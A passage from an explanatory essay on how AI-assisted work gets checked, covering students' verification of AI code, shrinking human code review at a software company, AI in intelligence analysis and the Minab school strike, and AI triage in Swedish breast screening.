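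"Did not verify" made up 7.4% of students' answers about checking AI output on individual work and 32.6% on team work. Students could name several methods, so these are shares of answers, not of students. Some of the rise may come from students who did not use AI and so had no output to verify. Reports of not using AI rose from 12.9% to 33.7% over the same assignments, and none of the four answers about checking that the paper lists covers that situation.

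The first team milestone shows how much this matters. Teams only had to choose a topic, write research questions and find data sources, with no coding. About 60% of the students did not use AI, and 61.4% of those who answered the question about checking said they had not verified its output. The percentages imply that about 51 students gave that answer and that only eight of them had used AI, so the other 43 or so had no output to verify.

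Nizamani and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the analysis with only the students who had used AI. Among them, reports of no verification rose only from 3.7% to 8.1%. The table separates the first milestone from the two later ones, which did involve coding. Its counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, and the same student can be counted once for each assignment.

| Reports from students who used AI | Individual assignments (242 reports) | First team milestone, no coding (38) | Later team milestones, with coding (147) |
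|---|---|---|---|
| Did not verify | 9 (4%) | 8 (21%) | 7 (5%) |
| Ran tests | 144 (60%) | 5 (13%) | 33 (22%) |

On the later milestones, students who used AI were about as likely to check its output in some way as they were on individual work. Most of the apparent rise in unverified work therefore comes from students who did not use AI, and much of the rest comes from a milestone with no code to test.

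Testing fell even on the milestones with coding, where only 22% of reports from AI users mentioned running tests, compared with 60% on individual assignments. Students still said they reasoned through the output, but that can miss mistakes that show up only when the code runs.

Nizamani and colleagues suggest that students may have expected a teammate to catch the errors, which would fit the social loafing experiments. But a teammate may have run the tests. Each student reported only their own checks, so a team that gave testing to one member would look careless in this survey. If each member of a four-person team independently has a 22% chance of running tests, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.78⁴, or about 63%, close to the rate for students working alone. One member's tests might not cover everyone's code, but the lower individual rate does not prove that more code went untested.

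Other evidence suggests a division of labor. Of 95 students, 18 generally used AI on individual work but not in teams, while only three did the reverse. Some of the 18 may have let a teammate handle the AI, or they may have felt uneasy about using it in front of others. The later milestones also included a written report and a presentation, so some students may have used AI for text that no test could check.

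The survey did not vary the time available, so it cannot show whether a deadline made matters worse. Competing deadlines may have contributed, since the first team milestone was due on the same day as an individual assignment on which 85% of students used AI.

A record of each team's tests would show whether its members divided the checking or each left it to the others. Nizamani and colleagues recommend that instructors grade evidence of verification, such as test logs, and hold each student in a team project accountable for verification.

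## Code review when AI doubles the output

Student teams often keep no record of who tested what, but software companies use tools that log who wrote each change, who approved it and when. Researchers have used these logs to study what happened to checking when developers at one company doubled their output with the help of AI.

### How companies check code

An author who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request. Automated tests run the new code and report failures. One or more colleagues read the change and comment on particular lines, and the author revises it until they approve or reject it. Someone then merges the approved code into the program. If the change causes trouble later, a developer can revert (undo) it.

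Testing and code review partly split the checking, since tests catch the failures somebody thought to test for, while reviewers can judge whether the change is a good idea. The rule for arbitration is clear. A reviewer who objects can block the merge, so an unresolved disagreement leaves the program unchanged. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists passing on knowledge and sharing ownership of the code as purposes of review, alongside finding defects.

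### A company that ordered twice as much

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and the 196,212 pull requests they submitted between January 2024 and April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues estimate that it raised output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.1, depending on how much of a late, company-wide rise it caused.

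The company also had more active developers by the end, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the pull requests were longer.

The table shows what human review those pull requests received. The last two columns convert the shares into rough counts, scaled so that the company had 100 pull requests at the start and 310 by the end.

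| Human review | Share at start | Share at end | Number at start | Number at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but only roughly in proportion to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number each reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. Nearly nine-tenths of the extra pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person at all.

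Approvals given without real checking cannot be counted from the logs, because reviewers who read a change carefully and find nothing wrong may also approve it without comment. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Among those who compared this with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said it now happened more often and 19% said less often. Only 9% of the developers invited took part, and those with complaints about review may have been more likely to respond.

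*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows the same trend across 224 organizations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers there wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests than they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 54% fewer on other pull requests. Longer code could explain some of the drop.

### How long reviews took

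Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took more than about 63 hours from the first saved work to the end of the review. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked at 66 hours and then fell. He and colleagues attribute the fall to the company letting more work skip human review, partly through automatic approval, rather than to faster reviewing.

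AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. This suggests they needed more attention from reviewers, although developers may have used AI for more complicated changes.

### What the AI reviewers took over

The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written with AI help. At least 74% must therefore have been both written with AI help and reviewed by AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) calls this closed-loop AI review. At least 22% must have been written with AI help and had no human reviewer.

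Reviewers cannot assume that the developers who submitted those changes read them first. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of reviewers said that at least half the time they came across authors who could not explain or justify a change. One interviewee said people push out whatever the agent produced and expect others to be "the checks and balances", which is an example of Hollnagel's "Will be checked by someone else". If the AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code, it will also miss some errors that the developer never looked for.

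He and colleagues did not measure how many defects the AI reviewers caught. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of the developers asked said their own reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees explained that AI could clear away small defects first. This division makes sense if the AI does its part reliably. But 54% of respondents said the AI's comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI.

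Code authors also have to act on the comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 60–70% of comments from language models remained unresolved. Some of those comments were probably wrong or trivial, but with so many unresolved, we can't infer much from 84% coverage about how many errors anyone corrected.

Most developers who used AI for reviewing thought it improved the quality and speed of their reviews. But they found it no easier than other developers did to keep up with the volume, and if anything slightly harder. A heavy load may have led them to use AI. AI reviewers may also attract more work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects after GitHub, a site where developers share code, introduced an AI reviewer in 2025. Projects that adopted it initially had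 a sharp increase in pull requests and in the work of reviewing them. Reviews of people's pull requests became faster, but pull requests from automated accounts, mostly simple rule-based bots, took longer to review and merge. A human still made the final decision on each one.

### What a revert rate misses

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and the share did not rise when a developer adopted AI. Developers opened more pull requests for bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they also opened more for new features, so they seem to have been busier in general.

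The results make a large, quickly visible decline in code quality unlikely. The company may have lost little by cutting back on human review, either because AI reviewers caught the same errors or because human comments hadn't caught many to begin with. However, a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Each of these steps can become less likely when people read less of the code.

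Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious error that gets past review. Developers soon notice half of these errors and revert the changes behind half of those they notice, which makes ten reverts. If the number of errors rises to 60, but developers notice only 40% of them and revert only 40% of those, there are still about ten reverts, even though 50% more errors got through. These numbers are invented, but developers could well revert a smaller share of the errors they notice, because AI makes it easier to write a fix instead. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. They had no records of the bugs, so they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

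The study can also miss a delayed problem because it measures the share of all pull requests that are reverts, without tracing each revert to the change it undid. When volume is growing, this compares reverts of older work with a larger amount of new work. The company's volume grew by roughly 9% a month on average. At that rate, the measure would understate the true revert rate by about 8% if developers reverted changes a month after merging them, and by about 40% if they did so after six months.

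Reverts are best at capturing errors that quickly break something people use. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how people viewed mail almost all the time, which the team realized only after merging it. Other errors are much less likely to lead to a revert:

- **Slow defects.** A fault may appear only after months of use or under unusual conditions. By then, other code may depend on the change, so repairing it is easier than undoing it.
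- **Security flaws.** Vulnerable code can work perfectly until an attacker finds it. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that AI-generated code can pass its functional tests and still contain hidden vulnerabilities.
- **Code nobody understands.** It may do its job for years, and the cost comes when somebody has to change it. Developers in Newman's survey were divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

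A company has to maintain its code for much longer than a hackathon team does, so it needs a measure that can detect these slow-to-appear problems.

### Measuring what got through

A company could estimate its false accepts directly by having experienced developers re-review a random sample of merged changes in depth, without seeing the first verdict. If they found serious errors in six of 200 changes, the true rate would probably be between about 1% and 6%. At half an hour per change, this would take 100 hours, which a company with hundreds of developers could spare. Separate samples of changes that received human comments, were approved without comment, or were reviewed only by AI would show where errors get through most often, although the company would have to allow for differences in how difficult the changes were to review.

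A second review can miss the same errors as the first, so the company could also plant known defects in test changes and count how many the reviewers catch, as the monitoring experiments did with automation failures. For security flaws and defects that take a long time to appear, it could trace each later incident to the change that caused it and count it under the month that change was merged, however late the incident occurred.

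None of this measures understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes comprehension audits to measure it. A simple version would be to ask the author or approver of a randomly chosen change to explain, without AI, what it does and what might break if somebody removed it.

### Is review the bottleneck?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that much of the extra code developers write with AI never becomes extra finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised commits, the small batches in which developers save their work, by 180%. Releases, the versions developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%.

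Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks at later stages, including review. They inferred these bottlenecks from how the gains shrink from stage to stage, using a model in which AI output is of little use without human effort. That effort could be reviewing, designing, testing or deciding what to release. They did not measure how long reviews took or how many pull requests were waiting.

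| Increase after adoption | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests opened | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |

With autocomplete, almost all of the loss between commits and releases came before anyone opened a pull request, and so before a reviewer would normally see the work. With agents, about two-fifths of the loss came before the pull request, measured on a logarithmic scale, which treats each stage as multiplying the one before. Review could be responsible for some of the rest.

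Even the later loss might not come from review. A team can put more improvements into each release without releasing more often. The estimates for releases cover a much smaller set of developers, because the researchers had to leave out anyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adopting the tool. The data also come only from public projects, where review may work differently than in companies. Review could still be the main bottleneck, but these results do not show that it is. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that AI does not do well.

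He and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they observed the reviews themselves. At that company, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number with human comments grew about 1.7 times. If the company had kept the share with comments at 39%, and reviewers could not have commented on any more, human review would have limited total growth to about 1.7 times. The company avoided this limit by merging more work that no colleague had commented on.

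Code authors could take over some of the checking. When Newman et al. asked developers which changes in working practice helped most, they most often chose expecting authors to review their own work, by hand or with AI, before submitting it. This is only a self-check, but it would spare reviewers mistakes that the author could easily have caught. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the amount and thoroughness of review, as well as for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

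## Intelligence analysis: review before release, and the Minab school strike

An intelligence agency does most of its checking before release because it cannot take back an assessment after a commander has acted on it, whereas a software company can undo a bad change and look up who approved it. The assessment's readers depend heavily on the agency's checking because they often cannot examine the evidence themselves.

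### How an agency checks an assessment

Intelligence work usually starts with a question from a customer, such as a minister or a commander. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) describe the usual cycle in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*. Agencies collect relevant information, translate and organize it, and pass it to analysts, who often have to reach a judgment from incomplete and contradictory reports.

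Sourcing rules make the later checks possible. American directives require analysts to cite the reports behind a judgment, describe how reliable they are and separate evidence from assumptions. A reviewer can then open a cited report and see whether it supports the sentence. NATO guidance also calls for two ratings, one for how likely something is and one for how confident the analyst is in that judgment, given the quality of the information. Likelihood is rated on a five-step scale, where "likely" means 60–90% and "highly likely" means more than 90%. Without a fixed scale, an author and a reviewer could agree on the word "likely" but mean different things by it. Because confidence is rated separately, an analyst can call an event likely with low confidence, for example when all the information points the same way but comes from one doubtful informant.

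The author next sends the draft to colleagues who follow related subjects, often at other agencies. This step, called coordination, mixes redundant and split checking. Everyone reads the same draft, but a missile engineer and a specialist in a country's politics look for different mistakes. Either may also have a report the author has never seen. Managers and editors then review the draft one after another, each knowing that earlier reviewers have passed it. In some of the monitoring experiments, second inspectors checked less when they could see a reliable partner's results.

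If agencies still disagree, a joint assessment can record the dissent in the text or in a footnote. Not every group can settle a disagreement this way. A company has to merge a code change or leave it out, and a surgeon has to operate or not. When an assessment contains two views, the commander has to choose between them, possibly with less time and knowledge than the analysts had.

A short deadline is likely to hurt coordination most, because it depends on other people finding time to read the draft and reply, whereas an author can add citations while writing. In 2002, American agencies had about three weeks to write a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programs. They did not send it to outside experts for review. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded that it saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear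 weapons program, and the bureau was right.

The judgment that Iraq had biological weapons was wrong, but no agency recorded a dissent from it. Much of the evidence for mobile weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up the story. Several agencies reviewed the draft, but their reviews were not independent checks on this point because they relied on him too. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check his story.

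### Where AI now comes in

AI is starting to help both write and check intelligence analysis. On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" in the coming years. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, these tools will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the rules for sound analysis. Ellis said they would not do the analysts' thinking. The agency first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

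Software could save reviewers time by comparing a draft with the standards. It can detect that a judgment lacks a source or a statement of confidence, leaving reviewers to consider whether the judgment is right. But this comparison does not verify the judgment, because it uses no evidence from outside the draft. A paragraph about Iraq's mobile laboratories could have cited its source, stated its uncertainty and discussed an alternative, and still have been false. If the same model drafts a judgment and then compares it with the standards, it may also miss its own mistakes, as in the closed-loop reviews of AI-written code.

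The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images for the US government, already distributes some products without human involvement. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in 2025 that these products are labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the label distinguishes between a machine analyzing the image and a machine distributing the result. Software fills in these details for each product.

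Whitworth said the label lets commanders, the defense secretary and the president "assess and possibly ask additional questions". This leaves some of the checking to whoever receives the product. A president has little time to examine a satellite image and probably no training in doing so, so the label helps only if a specialist is available to answer questions. The label also describes how NGA made the product but not how often such products are wrong, which would be more useful to a reader deciding whether to ask for a human check.

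Whitworth said that for targeting, warnings and the safety of navigation, the model may need to be "humble enough" to accept that a human must double-check. People at the agency have to decide beforehand which uses require that check, because the same image may be background for one reader and the basis for an attack for another.

### An experiment with soldiers working alone

Nitzl and colleagues tested how much AI helps with the first draft. They recruited 30 soldiers from an intelligence master's program at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a German military university, and excluded one because of a technical problem. Each participant worked alone for 30 minutes with the same 50 news articles about Syria to brief a commander on the poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest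 were unrelated to it.

Fourteen participants had an AI tool that answered questions with references to the articles, summarized articles, and tagged names and places. The other 15 had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search instead. For 25 minutes, participants answered questions and cited at least one article for each answer. They spent the last five minutes rating how likely various claims were and how confident they felt. Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, and the researchers used their answers as the standard.

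| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 18.2 | 11.5 | Yes |
| Points from short factual questions | 7.1 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Points from longer factual questions | 5.4 | 2.8 | Borderline |
| Points from questions that needed an argument | 5.7 | 4.1 | No |
| Distance from the experts' probability ratings (lower is better) | 0.85 | 1.04 | Yes, narrowly |
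| Distance from the experts' confidence ratings (lower is better) | 1.09 | 1.04 | No |

*The middle three rows add up the paper's scores for each type of question.*

The AI group's lead of nearly seven points is large, but with so few participants, the true advantage could be anywhere from about two to twelve points. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that AI helps mainly with direct factual questions. However, the AI group also scored about 40% higher on the questions that needed an argument, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit there.

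The AI group gave better answers in this experiment but was not more confident. Both groups rated their confidence lower than the experts did, and Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the participants felt they had not had time to analyze every relevant source. That would be a reasonable response to the deadline.

The correct answer to two of the questions was "none" or "nothing". One asked which other nations joined the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The AI search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that could serve as an answer.

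Sourcing rules help less against this kind of error. A reviewer can verify that a country took part in an air strike by opening one article, but verifying that no other country did requires knowing what all the relevant articles contain, which is the reading the AI was meant to save. A reviewer who opens the cited passage may still notice that it doesn't support the answer, but one in a hurry may be content to see a citation. The participants' average scores don't show how many of them opened the passage.

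The experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average, compared with half an hour for the AI group. Nitzl and colleagues see this difference as a sign that AI can save time. It is weak evidence, because the experts had no reason to hurry and their answers set the standard for completeness.

The participants had no colleagues to consult and no editor to satisfy, so the results apply to drafting and not to review. They were also students using an AI tool that is now old, and they worked on a single scenario. AI can evidently improve what one person produces in half an hour. The experiment did not test whether reviewers would catch the AI's remaining errors, and the monitoring experiments give some reason to expect that better drafts would make reviewers less watchful.

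### The analyst as arbiter

AI can also influence an assessment before anyone drafts it. One argument is that generative AI is turning analysts from people who make sense of evidence into people who judge reasoning a machine has already done. An analyst who asks a model how to approach a problem gets a framing and a set of hypotheses, and bases later judgments on them. The model's answers sound authoritative and tend toward mainstream interpretations. An analyst with a heavy workload may accept them uncritically, and junior analysts may have fewer of the conversations with mentors that teach them to judge evidence.

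This argument comes without data on how often analysts accept AI reasoning they should have rejected, or on whether their assessments have become worse. The German experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers supplied the questions and the articles, which left the AI little chance to influence how participants framed the problem.

If the argument is right, it matters most for coordination, which works best when colleagues bring different ideas. Suppose analysts at three agencies privately ask similar models what a troop movement means. They may come to the coordination meeting with the same explanation and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. None of them would know what the others had asked, as with the private AI sessions in the research sprint.

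People who share this concern want analysts to record which parts of a product came from AI and what prompts produced them. They also recommend retaining human dissent and devil's advocates, using several AI models, and keeping logs so that agencies can trace a wrong judgment. The prompts would be particularly useful to a reviewer, who could see which explanations the analyst never asked about.

### The strike on Minab

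On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the time as about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing began. The case has become the main example in arguments about AI and military targeting. Some facts are well established, but much of the account of how the strike happened depends on unnamed officials.

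The United States was almost certainly responsible for the strike. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this conflict. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Cooper heads US Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East.

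Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the missile's intended point of impact, Gulf News reports in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighboring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school's site was once part of that compound, but The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to show that the building had been fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016.

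There is no final count of the dead. The local prosecutor and Amnesty International both give 156. Shalev also reports an independent count of 157, of whom 123 were children. The UN experts put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media gave 168, and some early reports gave 175 or more. The lower figures seem more reliable because investigators counting separately reached nearly the same number.

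The Pentagon has still not published its findings. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the results in April. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which needed more examination. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). They were still unpublished on November 26, more than three weeks after the vote,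 when O'Connor wrote *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

The UN experts published their own report in September and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They had written to the US government three times without a reply, so they had to judge its decision mostly on evidence from other sources. The US State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

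### Who could have noticed

According to the investigation's preliminary findings, officers at Central Command apparently produced the strike coordinates from information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. TRT World, citing the New York Times, reports that this information was out of date. It still classified the building as a military site, although the school had been there for years.

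According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 and left a note that it was now a school. The note was in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database, and the people who selected targets never saw it. If this account is correct, the analyst had done the hardest part of the check more than six years before the strike.

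The finding stayed in the tool where the analyst wrote it. The analyst and the targeting officers may never have known of each other, whereas in the hidden-profile experiments the people who held the missing facts were in the same conversation as the others. An analyst who had entered the note could reasonably believe the job was done, and an officer who saw no warning in the database could reasonably assume that nobody had raised one.

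Others could have discovered the school independently. The officers who produced the coordinates could have checked the age of the entry, and imagery specialists could have compared old satellite pictures with new ones. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that such pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison. Public information could also have revealed the school. It had its own website and was active on social media, as a Reuters investigation found and *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* ("The deadly attack on a school in Iran") recounts.

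Whoever approved the strike could have asked for evidence that somebody had made one of these checks. The New York Times reported in March that investigators still did not know who had failed to verify the data. Several people may have had a duty to verify it, each assuming that someone earlier had done it or someone later would.

The way planners define a target can also hide an error like this one. The neighboring buildings did belong to the Revolutionary Guard, so a reviewer who asked whether the compound was still a military base would have got the right answer and still missed the school. Reviewers needed to check each building separately because the mistake concerned one building within the compound's old boundary.

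Adding reviewers would not have solved the problem if they all used the same database. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated entries, and that three reviewers each look at recent images and independently notice 80% of the changes. All three miss a given change only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so they probably approve none of the 20 targets unanimously. If they instead compare each target with its database entry, all three approve all 20. The second case resembles the agencies' reviews of the Iraq estimate.

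The UN experts describe the intelligence somewhat differently. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), they found that the United States relied on inadequately verified information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. They also criticized the United States for failing to update the targeting intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective. They considered this reckless, not merely negligent, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

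Both accounts could be true. Planners might have received a report about a commander and concluded that the person was in a building listed in their database as a naval facility. But the two accounts call for different checks. Planners would need fresh intelligence, perhaps gathered within hours of the attack, to confirm that a commander was present. Someone could have found out that the building had become a school at any time in the preceding years by looking at a recent photograph.

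### The case that speed was to blame

According to one reading of the strike, AI let the United States choose targets faster than people could validate them. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan attacks. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. According to Semafor, it cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

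Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target, so mistakes will follow. He also argued that leaders have confused a high number of strikes with progress toward winning. A commander who judges staff by how many targets they produce gives them little reason to spend time removing one. Similarly, the software company's goal for merged pull requests did not include review.

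If comparing old and new images of a site took 20 minutes, carefully checking 1,000 targets would have taken roughly 330 hours. That is one day's work for more than 40 people on eight-hour shifts, or a month's work for two. The deadline therefore matters much less if planners had the target list well before the war than if software proposed the targets on the day.

The missile arrived about an hour after the bombing began, so planners had probably selected the building earlier, though this is less certain because software can plan a strike in minutes. The school had stood there for years, and the analyst's reported note dates from 2019. The pace of the first day can explain why nobody made a final check, but not why the entry stayed wrong for so long.

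### The case that people and old data were to blame

The other reading is that the strike would have happened with any software. Semafor's sources blamed humans, not AI. An outdated entry leads to the wrong building whether an officer finds it in a program or on a paper list, and reviewers who saw only that entry had little reason to doubt it. Similar disasters happened before modern AI. O'Connor recalls that the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

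Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis said that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing military tasks. On this view, the software may have helped the military act faster on the false assumption about the school, though it did not create that assumption.

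The public evidence better supports this second reading's explanation of where the error came from. All the detailed accounts of the inquiry mention outdated information, and the reported note shows that the problem was years old. There is much less evidence about what the AI did. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, Central Command declined to comment. O'Connor mentions media reports that blamed over-reliance on AI, but the military's wide use of Maven does not show that Maven proposed the school.

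Whether this was overreliance on AI depends on how the building became a target. It was overreliance if Maven recommended the building and an officer approved it. If an officer took the building from a list that predated the software, the officer relied on a database instead. In either case, somebody approved the target without evidence that it was still military.

The software may also be at fault, even if people were to blame. A program that combines many sources can display an old entry beside fresh ones in the same format, so that the user has to look for its age. Feldstein warned that when machines do so much of the combining of intelligence, a design flaw can cause outsized problems. If Maven hid the age of an entry, or had no connection to the tool with the analyst's note, then the people who designed and bought it share the responsibility, for mistakes they made long before the strike.

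Speed also increases the harm from old data, even when it doesn't make any single check worse. If one entry in 200 is dangerously out of date, a military that attacks 20 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every ten days, which leaves time to discover the mistake and search for others like it. A military that attacks 1,000 in a day will hit about five before anybody has investigated the first. The two readings are therefore partly compatible, because old data can explain why the target was wrong, and a fast campaign can explain why nobody caught the error or why others might follow it.

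### Records that would settle it

The unpublished investigation may contain the evidence needed to decide between these accounts. Software logs could show whether Maven proposed the building or displayed an existing target, when it did so, and which entries the reviewers opened. The pace of the campaign was not the main cause if reviewers had weeks and never compared images, but it is hard to blame them for accepting the database entry if they had two minutes. A record of other targets that reviewers removed would also help, since one terrible error does not show how often the process worked.

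A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lewis considers assessing the effects of AI-assisted operations afterward the most important check, because a military that doesn't do it can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse. After February 28, staff could have searched the remaining target list for entries of a similar age. It is unclear whether anyone did, and the campaign continued for thousands more strikes.

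Lewis also says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. The Minab case suggests some inexpensive ones. A targeting program could show when someone last verified each building and send reviewers the oldest entries first. It could also collect notes from other intelligence tools. Most importantly, a note could block a strike until a named person had resolved it, as a code reviewer's objection blocks a merge.

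Under such a rule, many notes would be trivial or wrong, and commanders would lose some legitimate targets while officers checked the notes. But if one target in ten had a note and each note took half an hour to resolve, a list of 1,000 targets would need 50 hours of work, which a small staff could finish in a few days before a war. If the war had already started, commanders could attack the other 900 targets first.

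## Letting an AI score decide who checks: breast screening and fact-checking

Sending reviewers the oldest target entries first would be a form of triage. The best evidence on triage by an AI score comes from breast screening, where researchers have studied it in hundreds of thousands of women, using biopsies and cancer registries to find out who had cancer.

### Two readers for every scan

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. The two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further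 tests.

Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 had a scan that went to a conference. The clinics recalled 42 of those women and found cancer in six. The conference removes most of the false alarms that result from letting either reader flag a scan. It cannot catch a cancer that both readers missed, because only flagged scans reach it.

The time pressure here comes from workload. A scan can wait until tomorrow, but a radiologist may have hundreds of images to read each week, nearly all of them normal. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. The results below therefore apply to groups with too much to check, and less directly to a team that has minutes to decide.

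### The Swedish trial: one reader for most scans

The MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could determine which scans need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women screened at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned half to standard double reading and half to AI-supported reading. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

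In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. The developers had calibrated the software to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7% scored 10 in the trial. The software also flagged about the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

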